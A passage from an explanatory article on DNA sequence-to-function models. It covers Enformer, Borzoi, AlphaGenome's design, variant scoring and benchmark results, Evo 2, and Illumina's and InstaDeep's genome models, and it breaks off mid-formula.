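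That is too little, because about a quarter of the experimentally confirmed enhancers within Enformer's range lie in those outer two thirds. Karollus and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shortage of useful examples. Sequences that look like enhancers are equally common at every distance from a gene, but very few of the distant ones affect it, so a model has trouble learning which ones do. They expected that fixing this would take new kinds of data. Karollus is now one of AlphaGenome's co-authors.

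### Borzoi, and the choice between length and detail

Enformer's expression tracks count only the starts of RNA molecules. Calico's next model, Borzoi, predicts RNA coverage, which is the number of RNA fragments that match each place along a gene. Coverage is high over exons and falls over the sections that the cell cuts out, so one track reflects how much RNA the cell makes, how it splices the RNA and where the RNA ends. Linder, Srivastava and colleagues published the model in January 2025 in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model of gene regulation*, but three referees had already assessed the manuscript by October 2023, according to Nature Genetics' *Peer Review File*.

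RNA coverage is hard to predict because it requires both a long input and fine resolution. Genes are often longer than 100 kb, so the input has to be long. Exons are often shorter than 128 letters, so Enformer's 128-letter bins are too coarse to show their edges. A model that is both long and detailed soon needs too much computation, because attention calculates a weight for every pair of positions, and doubling the number of positions quadruples the number of pairs.

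The table shows the cost for 1 Mb. These models use powers of two, so 1 Mb here is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 letters.

| Letters per position | Positions in 1 Mb | Pairs of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,192 | 67 million |
| 32 | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |

Going from 128 letters per position to single letters multiplies the number of positions by 128 and the number of pairs of positions by 16,384. For 1 Mb of DNA and Enformer's 5,313 human tracks, the output would also grow from about 44 million predicted numbers to about 5.6 billion.

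Calico compromised on an input of 524,288 letters and an output in steps of 32. Even at that resolution, attention would have had to cover 16,384 positions and 268 million pairs, more than current chips could hold in memory without complicated workarounds. Borzoi therefore runs attention on 4,096 positions of 128 letters each, which reduces the pairs to 17 million. It then splits each position in two twice, to get back to steps of 32 letters, and restores the finer detail from the earlier convolution layers. Training one copy still took about 25 days on two graphics processors.

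Borzoi was better than Enformer at identifying causal eQTL variants, with a mean AUC of 0.794 against 0.747. It also predicted the size and direction of their effects better, with a correlation of 0.334 against 0.227, though this is still low. Across genes, its predicted expression had a correlation of 0.87 with the measurements. This fell to 0.58 when Linder and colleagues subtracted each gene's average to leave only the differences between tissues and cell types. Borzoi also missed most of the splicing differences between tissues and tended to predict the average pattern instead.

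By 2024, a researcher could predict exact splice sites with one model and account for distant enhancers with another, but no single model did both well. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes this trade-off between input length and resolution as the limit to overcome. AlphaGenome was designed to remove it by taking in 1 Mb of DNA and predicting many of its tracks at single-letter resolution.

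### The 2023 tests on real people's genomes

Two studies in 2023 found that the models were also weak at predicting which of two people expresses a given gene more. Most earlier tests had measured whether a model could tell active genes from inactive ones.

Both studies used DNA and gene expression data that other projects had already collected from volunteers. For each person and gene, the researchers put that person's variants into the reference sequence, ran the model on the maternal and paternal copies, and averaged the two predictions.

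*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 421 people, using 3,259 genes that each had a known eQTL. The average correlation between predicted and measured expression across genes within one person was 0.55 for Enformer and 0.52, 0.51 and 0.32 for the other three models. The correlations across people for a single gene centred close to zero for every model.

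Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA sequence*, ran Enformer on 839 people and 6,825 genes, with expression measured in the cerebral cortex. The mean correlation between predicted and measured expression across people was 0.01. For the gene DDX11, however, the correlation was 0.85, and Enformer had based its prediction on the same single variant that statisticians had identified as causal. For GSTM3 the correlation was −0.49, meaning that the people with the highest predicted expression tended to have the lowest measured expression. Enformer's predictions had a statistically significant relation to the measurements for 598 genes, and for 195 of these, about a third, the correlation was negative.

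The variants did contain usable information. PrediXcan, a much simpler method, fits a separate equation to each gene using data from many people. On the 1,570 genes where Sasse and colleagues could compare the two, PrediXcan had a mean correlation of 0.26 and Enformer 0.02. None of PrediXcan's significant predictions went in the wrong direction. The comparison isn't quite fair to Enformer, because PrediXcan learns directly from differences between people. PrediXcan also can't predict the effect of a variant that was absent from its training data, and predicting the effects of such variants is the main reason to want a model like Enformer.

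A model can accurately predict differences in expression between genes but fail to predict differences between people. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for three genes in three people, who carry zero, one or two copies of a variant near each gene. Each cell gives measured expression, then predicted expression.

| Gene | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 13 | 12 / 12 | 14 / 11 |
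| B | 100 / 115 | 110 / 110 | 120 / 105 |
| C | 1,000 / 1,150 | 1,100 / 1,100 | 1,200 / 1,050 |

The model ranks the genes perfectly within every column, with C highest, then B, then A, but within every row it ranks the people in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The differences between genes are so large that an error in the predicted effect of one variant is barely noticeable when genes are compared.

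The training data make this kind of error likely. Enformer learned from the human and mouse reference genomes, which contain many different genes but only one version of each. Two genes differ at thousands of letters, so a model can rank them by activity using many rough clues, such as a pattern that usually occurs near active genes but may not be what makes them active. Two people's versions of one gene are nearly identical, so these clues are the same for both. Predicting the difference in activity between them therefore depends on whether the model has learned the correct effects of the few letters that differ.

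Sasse and colleagues examined 256 genes and found that in 85% of them, five or fewer variants accounted for most of Enformer's predicted differences between people. In genes where Enformer predicted these differences in the wrong direction, the effects it predicted for these variants almost always had the opposite sign to the eQTL data. Most of the variants did not lie in any coherent sequence pattern that a transcription factor would bind.

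Huang and colleagues found that the models often predicted opposite directions for the same gene, which suggests noise in the models more than something peculiar about those genes. The models agreed better on how strongly their predictions tracked expression, regardless of direction. They were therefore fairly good at detecting that a variant affected expression, but bad at predicting whether it raised or lowered it.

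Neither study established where the mistake arises. A model might correctly predict that a variant weakens the binding of a transcription factor but get the effect on the gene wrong, or it might already be wrong about the binding. DeepSEA's good results on open chromatin fit the first explanation, but they covered only its most confident predictions, and Huang and colleagues' preliminary tests of such predictions also left room for improvement.

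An obvious remedy is to train on many people's genomes. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* later reported that training Enformer this way improved its predictions for people who were not in the training data, but not for genes that were not in it. DeepMind did not aim to solve this problem with AlphaGenome. Avsec and Latysheva call personal genomes "a known challenge for AI models" and say they concentrated on the effects of individual variants instead.

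## June 2025 to January 2026: how AlphaGenome works and what its tests found

DeepMind announced AlphaGenome on 25 June 2025, seven months before the finished paper appeared in Nature. DeepMind combined the 1 Mb input with single-letter detail mostly by rearranging parts from earlier models.

### From a million letters to thousands of tracks

The input is a table with 1,048,576 rows, one for each letter of DNA, and four columns, for A, C, G and T. Each row has a 1 in the column of its letter and a 0 in the other three. The user also specifies whether the DNA is human or mouse.

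A convolutional encoder processes this table first. It detects patterns, as the earlier networks did, and shortens the sequence until 8,192 positions remain, each representing 128 letters.

A transformer, a stack of attention layers like Enformer's, then connects positions across the whole 1 Mb. During training, DeepMind split each sequence across four chips, which exchanged information in these layers, according to Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, the page that accompanies the model's weights.

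AlphaGenome handles DNA contacts separately because each measurement belongs to a pair of places. The network divides the DNA into 512 stretches of 2,048 letters and builds a table with a row and a column for each stretch. Each of the table's 262,144 cells holds information about how two stretches relate. AlphaFold 2 has a comparable table for pairs of amino acids.

The decoder then expands the 8,192 positions back to 1,048,576. Like Borzoi's decoder, it restores fine detail from the encoder's earlier layers, but it continues down to single letters. Engineers call this design a U-Net because its diagram forms a U, going down to a coarse level and then back up.

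This arrangement keeps the computation manageable, because AlphaGenome runs attention only on the 8,192 coarse positions and uses convolution for the fine detail. The output is still large, with about 700 million predicted numbers per input sequence for the 667 human RNA-seq tracks alone.

Last, separate output layers produce 11 kinds of prediction, three of them for splicing. These add up to 5,930 tracks for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA.

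AlphaGenome has three splicing outputs. The first gives the probability that a letter is a splice site, as SpliceAI does. The second estimates how often the cell uses that site in a given tissue. The third predicts junctions, meaning which two ends the cell joins after a cut, and how much RNA contains each junction. In a gene with three exons, for example, the cell normally joins exon 1 to exon 2 and exon 2 to exon 3. If a variant makes it skip exon 2 half the time, a new junction appears between exons 1 and 3, even though the cell already used both of the splice sites involved. A list of splice sites would not show which ends the cell had joined. Avsec and Latysheva describe AlphaGenome as the first model to predict the position and strength of junctions directly from DNA.

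### Two genomes, 64 teachers and a student

DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on the human and mouse reference genomes, paired with measurements from four public collections: ENCODE, GTEx, 4D Nucleome and FANTOM5. Adam Kosiorek, one of the model's developers, wrote in the abstract of a keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that this amounts to just two training examples. The human genome divides into only about 3,000 separate windows of 1 Mb. To get more training examples from each window, DeepMind stored 2,048 extra letters at each end so that the training program could shift the window slightly each time it was used.

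For every window, the model predicts the tracks and the training program calculates the error. *Dark DNA Unveiled*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counts 19 separate penalties for different kinds of error. One compares the predicted and measured distributions of RNA along the sequence. Another penalises errors in identifying the places where a cell starts to cut. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. DeepMind kept some stretches of DNA out of training so that it could test the model on new sequences.

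One such training run took four hours, and Avsec and Latysheva say it needed half the computation DeepMind had used for Enformer. It ran on 256 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Four chips worked on each sequence, so the full set could process 64 sequences at once.

The figure of half Enformer's training compute covers a single model without the second stage of training, but most users run a model produced by both stages. DeepMind first trained 64 models of identical design, the teachers. It then trained one new model, the student, to reproduce their predictions, a method known as distillation. If each teacher took half as much compute as Enformer, the 64 together took about 32 times as much as Enformer, not counting the student's training.

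The student benefits from learning the average of its teachers' predictions. Suppose four teachers predict that a variant changes a gene's expression by −0.9, −0.6, −0.8 and +0.3 on a logarithmic scale. The student minimizes its squared error by predicting their average, −0.5. Mistakes that differ between teachers partly cancel out, while an effect that most of them learned remains. This is a sensible response to the 2023 finding that models often disagreed about the direction of a variant's effect. But averaging can't correct an error that all the teachers share, and they all learned from the same two genomes.

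Distillation also makes it possible to train the student on mutated DNA. Ordinary training needs a laboratory measurement for each sequence, and almost none of the possible mutations have been measured. The teachers can predict tracks for any sequence, so DeepMind introduced random mutations and trained the student on the teachers' predictions for the altered DNA. The training data therefore included many sequences like those users later ask the student to score, though paired with predictions rather than measurements from cells.

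This second stage ran on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. The finished student model makes its predictions in one pass, which avoids running 64 models and averaging their results. Avsec and Latysheva say it can score a variant's effect on all the tracks in a second.

### How the model scores a variant

To score a variant, the software compares the model's predictions for the reference letter and the changed letter, as in the open-chromatin example earlier. For gene expression, it averages the predicted RNA over the gene's exons. Google DeepMind gives the score as

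score = ln(mean with the changed letter + 0.001) − ln(mean with the reference letter + 0.001)

The table works this out for three invented genes.

| Gene | Mean, reference letter | Mean, changed letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weakly expressed | 0.049 | 0.199 | ln(0.200 / 0.050) = 1.39 |
| B, strongly expressed | 9.999 | 10.149 | ln(10.150 / 10.000) = 0.01 |
| C, silent | 0 | 0.001 | ln(0.002 / 0.001) = 0.69 |

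Predicted RNA rises by 0.15 in both A and B, but this is a fourfold increase for A and barely noticeable for B. A drop would give a negative score. The formula adds 0.001 so that the software doesn't have to take the logarithm of zero for genes like C. A weakness of such scores is that a trace of RNA from a silent gene counts as a doubling, as in C. The software can report the gene's predicted activity alongside the change, which helps users spot such cases.

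AlphaGenome scores a variant's effect on every gene in the window for every RNA-seq track. With 20 genes and 667 tracks, a single variant has 13,340 expression scores. Raw scores are hard to compare across different kinds of track because a score that is ordinary for one may be extreme for another. The first AlphaGenome therefore also offers quantile scores, which rank a variant's score against those of common variants, according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*.

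For splicing, the paper combines the three outputs into one number. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* gives the formula:

splicing score = largest change in site probability + largest change in site usage + (largest change in junctions) / 5

The score divides junction changes by 5 because they come out as larger numbers. A variant with changes of 0.8, 0.6 and 2.0 would score 0.8 + 0.6 + 2.0/5 = 1.8. Most variants score between 0 and 6, and DeepMind's rule of thumb is that a score above 1 usually means a large effect. The score measures how much splicing changes but not in which direction.

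Insertions and deletions shift every letter that follows, so the software realigns the two predictions before comparing them. It replaces the inserted stretch with the highest value predicted within it and treats deleted letters as having no signal.

### The tests in the Nature paper

DeepMind ran 50 tests. In 24 of them, models predicted tracks for DNA that had been left out of training. In the other 26, they predicted the effects of variants, and DeepMind compared these predictions with eQTL studies, laboratory experiments and clinical records.

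Each test compared AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model available for that task, whether a specialist or a generalist. In most of the expression tests, that model was Borzoi. The splicing tests used Pangolin, DeltaSplice and AbSplice, which deal only with splicing. Other specialists included ChromBPNet, which predicts open chromatin letter by letter, and Orca, which predicts DNA contacts. DeepMind ran all the models itself on the same type of processor, so the comparison was consistent, but it lacked the outside judges and hidden answers of CASP.

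AlphaGenome matched or beat the competing model in 22 of the 24 track tests. DeepMind ran these tests on models from the first stage of training, without distillation. One of the largest gains was in predicting RNA-seq coverage at single letters, where AlphaGenome's correlation with the measurements was 0.59, 28% higher than Borzoi's. But Borzoi was designed to predict coverage in steps of 32 letters. When DeepMind compared the two models at that resolution, AlphaGenome's correlation was 0.78, only 4.6% higher than Borzoi's.

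AlphaGenome predicted how a gene's expression differs between cell types with a correlation of 0.57, against about 0.50 for Borzoi, a gain that resolution does not explain. Calico had reported 0.58 for Borzoi on a similar test with its own data, so these figures are only comparable within one paper. For DNA contacts, AlphaGenome's correlation on whole maps was 0.79, 6% higher than Orca's. On the differences in contacts between cell types, which both models predict badly, its correlation was 0.42, 42% higher than Orca's.

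Several of the other track results were close to ties. AlphaGenome was 1.0% better than DeltaSplice at finding splice sites and 1.6% better than ChromBPNet at predicting one measure of open chromatin at single-letter resolution. It was 0.3% worse than Enformer, a model from 2021, at predicting CAGE tracks at 128-letter resolution.

The variant tests matter more for the model's purpose, and DeepMind used the distilled student for them. Some measure how well the predicted effects correlate with the measured ones, including whether they go up or down. Others test whether the model can pick out the variants that have an effect from a larger set.

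For most tests of the second kind, DeepMind used a measure called auPRC, which is higher when a model ranks the causal variants nearer the top of its list. Suppose three variants in a set of ten are causal, and the model ranks them first, second and fifth. The share of its picks that are right is 1 out of 1 at the first causal variant, 2 out of 2 at the second and 3 out of 5 at the third. The average of these shares is 0.87, which is close to the auPRC. A random ranking of a large set in which 30% of the variants were causal would score about 0.3. Guessing scores lower when causal variants are rarer, so an auPRC of 0.2 can be poor in one test and useful in another.

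The table gives a selection of the results from Google DeepMind's page. The opponents' scores are approximate, worked out from the percentage gains.

| Task | Opponent | Opponent's score | AlphaGenome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find rare variants behind unusual splicing | Pangolin | 0.14 | 0.22 | +59.1% |
| Predict eQTL effects, with direction | Borzoi | 0.39 | 0.49 | +25.5% |
| Find causal variants for open chromatin | Borzoi | 0.44 | 0.52 | +18.0% |
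| Find causal variants for splicing | Pangolin | 0.67 | 0.76 | +13.9% |
| Match enhancers to their genes | Borzoi | 0.66 | 0.75 | +13.0% |
| Predict effects on open chromatin, with direction | ChromBPNet | 0.65 | 0.70 | +7.7% |
| Find harmful variants near splice sites | Pangolin | 0.55 | 0.57 | +3.7% |
| Predict effects on transcription factor binding, with direction | Borzoi | 0.54 | 0.55 | +2.8% |
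| Find variants that disturb splicing in the MFASS experiment | Pangolin | 0.54 | 0.51 | −5.7% |

The eQTL result is probably the most important one. The 2023 studies had found that models were especially bad at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression, and AlphaGenome improved on Borzoi here by a wide margin. But with a correlation of 0.49, it still gets the size or direction of many variants' effects wrong. The test also scores variants one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the model can add up the effects of all the variants in one person's genome.

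AlphaGenome was also better than Borzoi at identifying which eQTL variants are causal. When DeepMind used AlphaGenome's score directly, the AUC was 0.71, a gain of 5.4%. When it used known examples to train a small additional program on the model's scores, the AUC rose to 0.80 and the gain to 15.6%. This suggests that AlphaGenome's predictions contain information about causality that no single score captures.

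AlphaGenome's largest percentage gain in splicing came from a test with low scores. Pangolin scored about 0.14 at finding the rare variants behind unusual splicing, and AlphaGenome scored 0.22. That is a clear improvement, but most entries in a list with that score would still be wrong. After extra training on known examples, AlphaGenome reached 0.28, 13% better than AbSplice, which is built for this task. Percentage gains also need careful reading on ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease. AlphaGenome improved by 3.7% for variants near splice sites and 13.7% for missense variants, but both gains were about 0.02. The missense percentage is larger because the scores were so low, 0.18 against 0.16. Low scores are unsurprising there, since most harmful missense variants damage the protein without affecting splicing.

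MFASS is the only variant test in which another model, Pangolin, outperformed AlphaGenome. In that experiment, researchers inserted short pieces of human DNA, each containing an exon and a variant, into artificial genes and measured whether cells still kept the exon. Pangolin's narrower focus may be an advantage there, because the inserted DNA lacks the natural surroundings that AlphaGenome's long input normally supplies.

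In the Nature paper, AlphaGenome matched or exceeded the best outside model in 25 of 26 variant tests, up from 24 in DeepMind's June 2025 announcement. This count gives a 2.8% lead the same weight as a 25% lead. AlphaGenome's advantage is largest in predicting the direction of eQTL effects, finding causal variants and linking enhancers to genes. In several other tests, the specialist models are nearly as good, but a researcher would need a different one for each measurement.

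### A leukaemia mutation as a worked example

DeepMind used variants near the gene TAL1 to show why a single model for all these measurements is useful. TAL1 is wrongly switched on in some cases of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of immature immune cells. *Reactivation of a TAL1 progenitor cell enhancer region by non-coding somatic variants* (2026) reports abnormal TAL1 activity in about 30% of childhood cases. In many of these patients, doctors could find no rearranged chromosome to explain it.

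Laboratories had explained part of this long before AlphaGenome. *The role of noncoding mutations in blood cancers* (Rahman and Mansour, 2019) reports that Mansour's group found insertions of 2 to 18 letters at one precise spot before the start of TAL1, in 5.5% of childhood cases that the group had not preselected. The group's original paper, *An oncogenic super-enhancer formed through somatic mutation of a noncoding intergenic element* (2014), reports that once MYB attaches to the extra letters, it brings in an enzyme, CBP, that adds a chemical mark called H3K27ac to nearby histones. Active enhancers carry this mark. The result is a super-enhancer, an unusually large and strong enhancer, that drives TAL1.

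Two further findings show that the insertion is the cause. Patients have it on only one of their two copies of the chromosome, and in the leukaemia cell line Jurkat, Mansour's group found that TAL1 was active on the copy with the insertion and silent on the other. Both copies are exposed to the same transcription factors in the same cell, so the difference must come from the DNA or its packing. When the group cut out the insertion with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the super-enhancer collapsed, TAL1 expression fell, and the cells became less viable, according to *Etiology of super-enhancer reprogramming and activation in cancer*.

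A separate team looked at the histones on each copy. *Site- and allele-specific polycomb dysregulation in T-cell leukaemia* (2015) reports that the copy with the insertion had lost H3K27me3, a mark of silenced DNA, and gained H3K27ac, while the normal copy had not changed.

Google DeepMind's *Example analysis workflow* collects 32 records of TAL1 mutations from four earlier studies. They fall in three places:

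- 28 records are insertions or small replacements before the gene's start, all beginning within six letters of one another.
- Two are the same single-letter change, from C to T, inside a section of the gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA.
- Two are insertions beyond the far end of the gene, about 27 kb from the main cluster.

The original studies had concluded that all three groups increase TAL1 expression.

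DeepMind's main example is the 12-letter insertion in Jurkat. The training data had no exact match for the cell in which the leukaemia begins, so DeepMind used tracks from an early blood-forming cell, the closest available. It ran the model with and without the 12 letters and subtracted one set of tracks from the other.

With the insertion, AlphaGenome predicted more RNA from TAL1. At the insertion itself, it predicted more H3K27ac and more of a second enhancer mark. Near the start of TAL1, it predicted more open chromatin and more of a mark found at the starts of active genes, and along the gene, more of the mark that accompanies copying into RNA. It also predicted less of two marks of silenced DNA, one of them H3K27me3. Together, these changes suggest that the insertion creates an enhancer that activates TAL1. Laboratory experiments had found the same thing, including the replacement of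 H3K27me3 by H3K27ac.

Because AlphaGenome predicts both RNA and chromatin, it can connect the new enhancer to the increase in TAL1 expression, which gives researchers a mechanism to test. RNA predictions alone would not have shown how expression increases, and a model limited to chromatin would have found the enhancer without identifying the gene it affects.

DeepMind also checked whether the specific letters inserted mattered, because inserting any DNA might change the model's predictions. It compared the real mutations' effect on predicted TAL1 expression with the effect of random sequences of the same length at the same positions. According to the Nature paper's abstract, AlphaGenome "accurately recapitulates the mechanisms" of the variants near TAL1.

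"Recapitulates" is accurate, because DeepMind chose a case whose answer had been in print for over a decade. It knew which gene, cell type and marks to look at, whereas a researcher with an unexplained variant has thousands of scores and doesn't know which ones matter. The example shows the value of predicting many measurements together. It does not test the 1 Mb input, because the main cluster lies less than 10 kb from the gene, a distance that even Basenji2 could cover.

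### The limits that DeepMind states

The first limit Avsec and Latysheva mention is that AlphaGenome, like earlier models, still has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100 kb from its gene. When a gene is at the centre of the input, the sequence extends about 500 kb to each side, so most of it is in the range where the model often can't predict the DNA's influence on the gene. Karollus and colleagues had found the same problem in Enformer and attributed it to a lack of useful examples.

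The second weakness is in predicting how cell types differ. DeepMind calls better predictions of cell- and tissue-specific patterns a priority for future work. In its tests on DNA contacts, the model was much worse at predicting differences between cell types than at predicting whole maps. *AlphaGenome: a framework for integrated regulatory variant interpretation* (2026), a commentary by outside scientists, adds that splicing effects specific to one tissue also remain difficult to predict in some contexts. This matters in medicine because a variant often causes disease through only one tissue. If the model predicts much the same effect in every tissue, it can identify a suspicious variant but can't show which tissue is involved in the disease.

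AlphaGenome's software accepts any sequence of DNA letters, but DeepMind has not measured how well its models perform on other species, artificial DNA or large rearrangements of the genome. DeepMind also has not designed or validated AlphaGenome for clinical decisions. Nature Asia reports that the researchers think the model could be extended to cover more species and more kinds of non-coding sequence.

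The last limit is that AlphaGenome predicts what a variant does to RNA and chromatin, while disease also depends on how the body develops, on the environment and on many other genes. In the leukaemia example, the model predicted that 12 extra letters would activate TAL1. Its output could not have shown that an active TAL1 helps turn an immature immune cell into a cancer cell, which DeepMind knew from decades of cancer research.

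## 2025 and 2026: the genome models of other companies and institutes

In February 2025, four months before DeepMind announced AlphaGenome, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released a DNA language model called Evo 2. It was trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species without any laboratory tracks, whereas AlphaGenome was trained on thousands of tracks but only two genomes. Illumina and the AI company InstaDeep have tried other combinations of evolutionary and laboratory data, and several studies have compared DNA language models with models trained on laboratory tracks on the same tasks.

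### Evo 2

Arc began in 2021 with $650 million from its founding donors, Costa writes in *Massive Foundation Model for Biomolecular Sciences Now Available via NVIDIA BioNeMo*. It built Evo 2 with the chip maker Nvidia, which supplied computing power and engineers, and with scientists at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. The preprint came out on 19 February 2025, and Nature published the paper in March 2026.

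The first Evo, from November 2024, trained on 300 billion letters from bacteria and similar microbes and the viruses that infect them. For Evo 2, the developers added animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Nvidia's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* puts the new data set at 8.85 trillion letters, from 15,032 genomes of such organisms and 113,379 genomes of microbes without a nucleus. The developers grouped nearly identical genomes of organisms with a nucleus and kept one from each group (Nvidia, 2025). The 3 billion letters of the human genome make up about 0.03% of the total.

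The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so it went over some of the data more than once. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), training took several months on more than 2,000 H100 processors. Marrogi and McCarty write in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* that it used about 150 times as much computation as was used for AlphaFold. For safety, the developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data.

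Evo 2 takes in up to 1 Mb, like AlphaGenome, but it works on single letters throughout. Attention in every layer would be very expensive at that length, so Evo 2 relies mostly on convolutions. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, describe three kinds of layer, which alternate through the network:

- Short filters cover about seven letters and pick up local patterns.
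- Medium filters cover about 128 letters.
- Long filters stretch over the whole sequence.

An ordinary convolution applies the same filter to every sequence. Here each layer also multiplies the filter's output by other values it calculates from the same DNA, so a pattern can count for more in one sequence than in another. A few attention layers between these layers help the model retrieve specific information from distant parts of the sequence.

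Ku and colleagues compared this mixture with alternatives by training models of 7 billion weights on 400 billion letters each. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of letters a model is still choosing between. A perplexity of 4 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The mixture reached 2.83, compared with 3.09 for a model that used only attention. The mixture also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster at the sizes Arc needed.

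The developers did most of the training on windows of 8,192 letters and then lengthened the windows in stages. In the model with 7 billion weights, perplexity fell from 2.78 at about 32 kb to 2.60 at 1 Mb. Distant DNA evidently helps the model guess the next letter, though some of the improvement may come from the extra training. This doesn't show that the model has learned which enhancer controls which gene, because a repeat of the sequence elsewhere in the window would also make the next letter easier to guess.

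### Scoring a variant by its probability

Evo 2 has no tracks to compare, so a user compares the probabilities of two sequences. The model reads the same stretch of DNA once with the original letter and once with the changed one. The score is

score = mean log-likelihood of the changed sequence − mean log-likelihood of the original

Suppose a variant changes the T in GATAAG to a C, breaking the pattern that GATA transcription factors attach to. The table gives invented probabilities.

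| Position | Original letter | Probability | Changed sequence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0.25 | G | 0.25 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 3 | T | 0.60 | C | 0.10 |
| 4 | A | 0.80 | A | 0.40 |
| 5 | A | 0.70 | A | 0.35 |
| 6 | G | 0.50 | G | 0.50 |

The first two letters keep their probabilities because the model reads from left to right. The C is less probable than the T, and it also makes the next two letters less expected, since the model no longer recognises the start of a familiar pattern. The logarithms of the three ratios add up to

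ln(0.10/0.60) + ln(0.40/0.80) + ln(0.35/0.70) = −1.79 − 0.69 − 0.69 = −3.18

to within rounding, so the changed sequence is 24 times less probable. If these six letters sit in a window of 8,192 and nothing else changes, the score is −3.18 / 8,192, or about −0.0004. Scores for real variants are about this small, and only their order matters.

A low score suggests that evolution has tended to keep the original letter, but it can't show where in the body that letter matters. Evo 2 would return a single number even if the variant above switched off an enhancer in red-cell precursors and did nothing in a nerve cell.

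The best-known test of this method uses BRCA1, a gene whose protein repairs damaged DNA. Some variants of the gene raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2018 a laboratory measured how well the protein still worked after each of 3,893 single-letter changes. Nvidia's *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2* describes how the developers separated the variants that destroyed the protein's function from all the others, including those with intermediate effects. They scored each variant in a window of 8,192 letters, without showing the model any examples from either group.

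The AUC was 0.74 for a version of Evo 2 with 1 billion weights and 0.87 for the one with 7 billion. Arc instead announced "over 90% accuracy" for Evo 2, without stating the measure or the size of the model. Both results are impressive for a model trained without labels. But the test only measures whether the protein from a single gene still works, so it provides little evidence about distant enhancers. Its windows were also less than 1% of the length Evo 2 can take.

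Other developers get better results from Evo 2 by training a small program on its internal values. Goodfire, an AI research laboratory that worked with Arc, did this with ClinVar and reports an AUC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants. A mixed collection like ClinVar can make the task easier, because some types of variant are harmful far more often than others. In an outside test of Evo 2 on farm animals, for example, the AUC was 0.92 across all types of variant and 0.84 when the researchers compared only variants of the same type, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

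Evo 2 can also write DNA one letter at a time, sampling each letter from its predicted probabilities. Arc trained it further on viruses similar to ΦX174, which infects bacteria, and had it generate new ones. Of 285 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The developers needed sequence-to-function models to design DNA that behaves in a chosen way inside mammalian cells. Evo 2 proposed many sequences, Enformer and Borzoi predicted how open each would be, and the program kept the best and extended them. The team spelled "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code, with open and closed stretches of DNA as the signals. When collaborators put the sequences into mouse stem cells, the measured pattern matched the predicted one with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95. Designs meant to be open in one human cell line and closed in another were harder, and only 4 of 24 produced more than a twofold difference.

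### Illumina's models for rare disease

Illumina's customers include hospitals that look for the cause of a patient's rare disease, and each of its models covers one way a variant can do harm. SpliceAI covers splicing, PrimateAI-3D covers changes to proteins, and PromoterAI covers promoters, the stretches of DNA just before a gene where copying into RNA begins.

PrimateAI-3D scores missense variants and, like AlphaMissense, learned from how common variants are in populations. Illumina (2025) describes PrimateAI-3D as "effectively trained on evolution itself". Both models score very well on ClinVar, but they have an advantage because ClinVar's experts also use population frequencies when they decide which variants are harmful. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with GPN-Star, a model that does not train on human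 population frequencies. GPN-Star overtook PrimateAI-3D on ClinVar once its scores were adjusted with those frequencies. On a different set of missense variants, which statisticians had linked to 65 traits in the UK Biobank, GPN-Star beat both PrimateAI-3D and AlphaMissense by a wide margin without any adjustment.

*Predicting expression-altering promoter mutations with deep learning*, published in Science in 2025, describes PromoterAI. Its developers finished the training with a curated list of rare promoter variants found in people whose expression of a gene is far outside the normal range. Enformer and AlphaGenome had no such measured examples of a variant changing expression. PromoterAI's score runs from −1, for a strong fall in expression, to +1, for a strong rise, according to PyPI's *PromoterAI*. The training examples therefore bear directly on whether a variant raises or lowers expression,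 which earlier models had so often got wrong.

Novakovsky (2025), one of PromoterAI's developers, reported that before the last stage of training, the model was better than Enformer and about as good as Borzoi. The developers then trained all three on the same promoter variants. Enformer and Borzoi improved but remained behind, so PromoterAI had some advantage in predicting promoter effects beyond the examples themselves. Novakovsky also found that new variants cause extreme expression more easily by breaking an existing control element than by creating one, so cases like the TAL1 insertion, which creates one, are less typical.

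Illumina estimates that promoter variants contribute up to 6% of the genetic causes of rare diseases. Adding splice variants raises the share to 20%, according to The Scientist's *AI Tool Identifies Disease-Driving Promoter Mutations*. Illumina also says that using its three models together can double the diagnostic yield, the share of patients for whom a test finds the cause. Clinics would need to confirm the company's figure on their own patients.

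### What laboratory data add to a language model

InstaDeep's Nucleotide Transformer began as a DNA language model. An early version trained for a month on 128 processors. The latest, NTv3, trains in two stages. It first learns to fill in hidden letters from the DNA on both sides, then also learns to predict laboratory measurements, so it belongs to both families. Researchers can test the same network before and after the second stage, which gives unusually clean evidence of what the measurements contribute.

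Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *BEND 2.0*, ran that comparison, along with tests of Evo 2, AlphaGenome and others. A language model has no output for splicing or expression, so the researchers needed a fair way to question it. They left each network's weights unchanged and recorded its internal values for the original and the changed sequence. They then fitted a simple weighted sum,

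predicted effect = w · (values for the changed sequence − values for the original)

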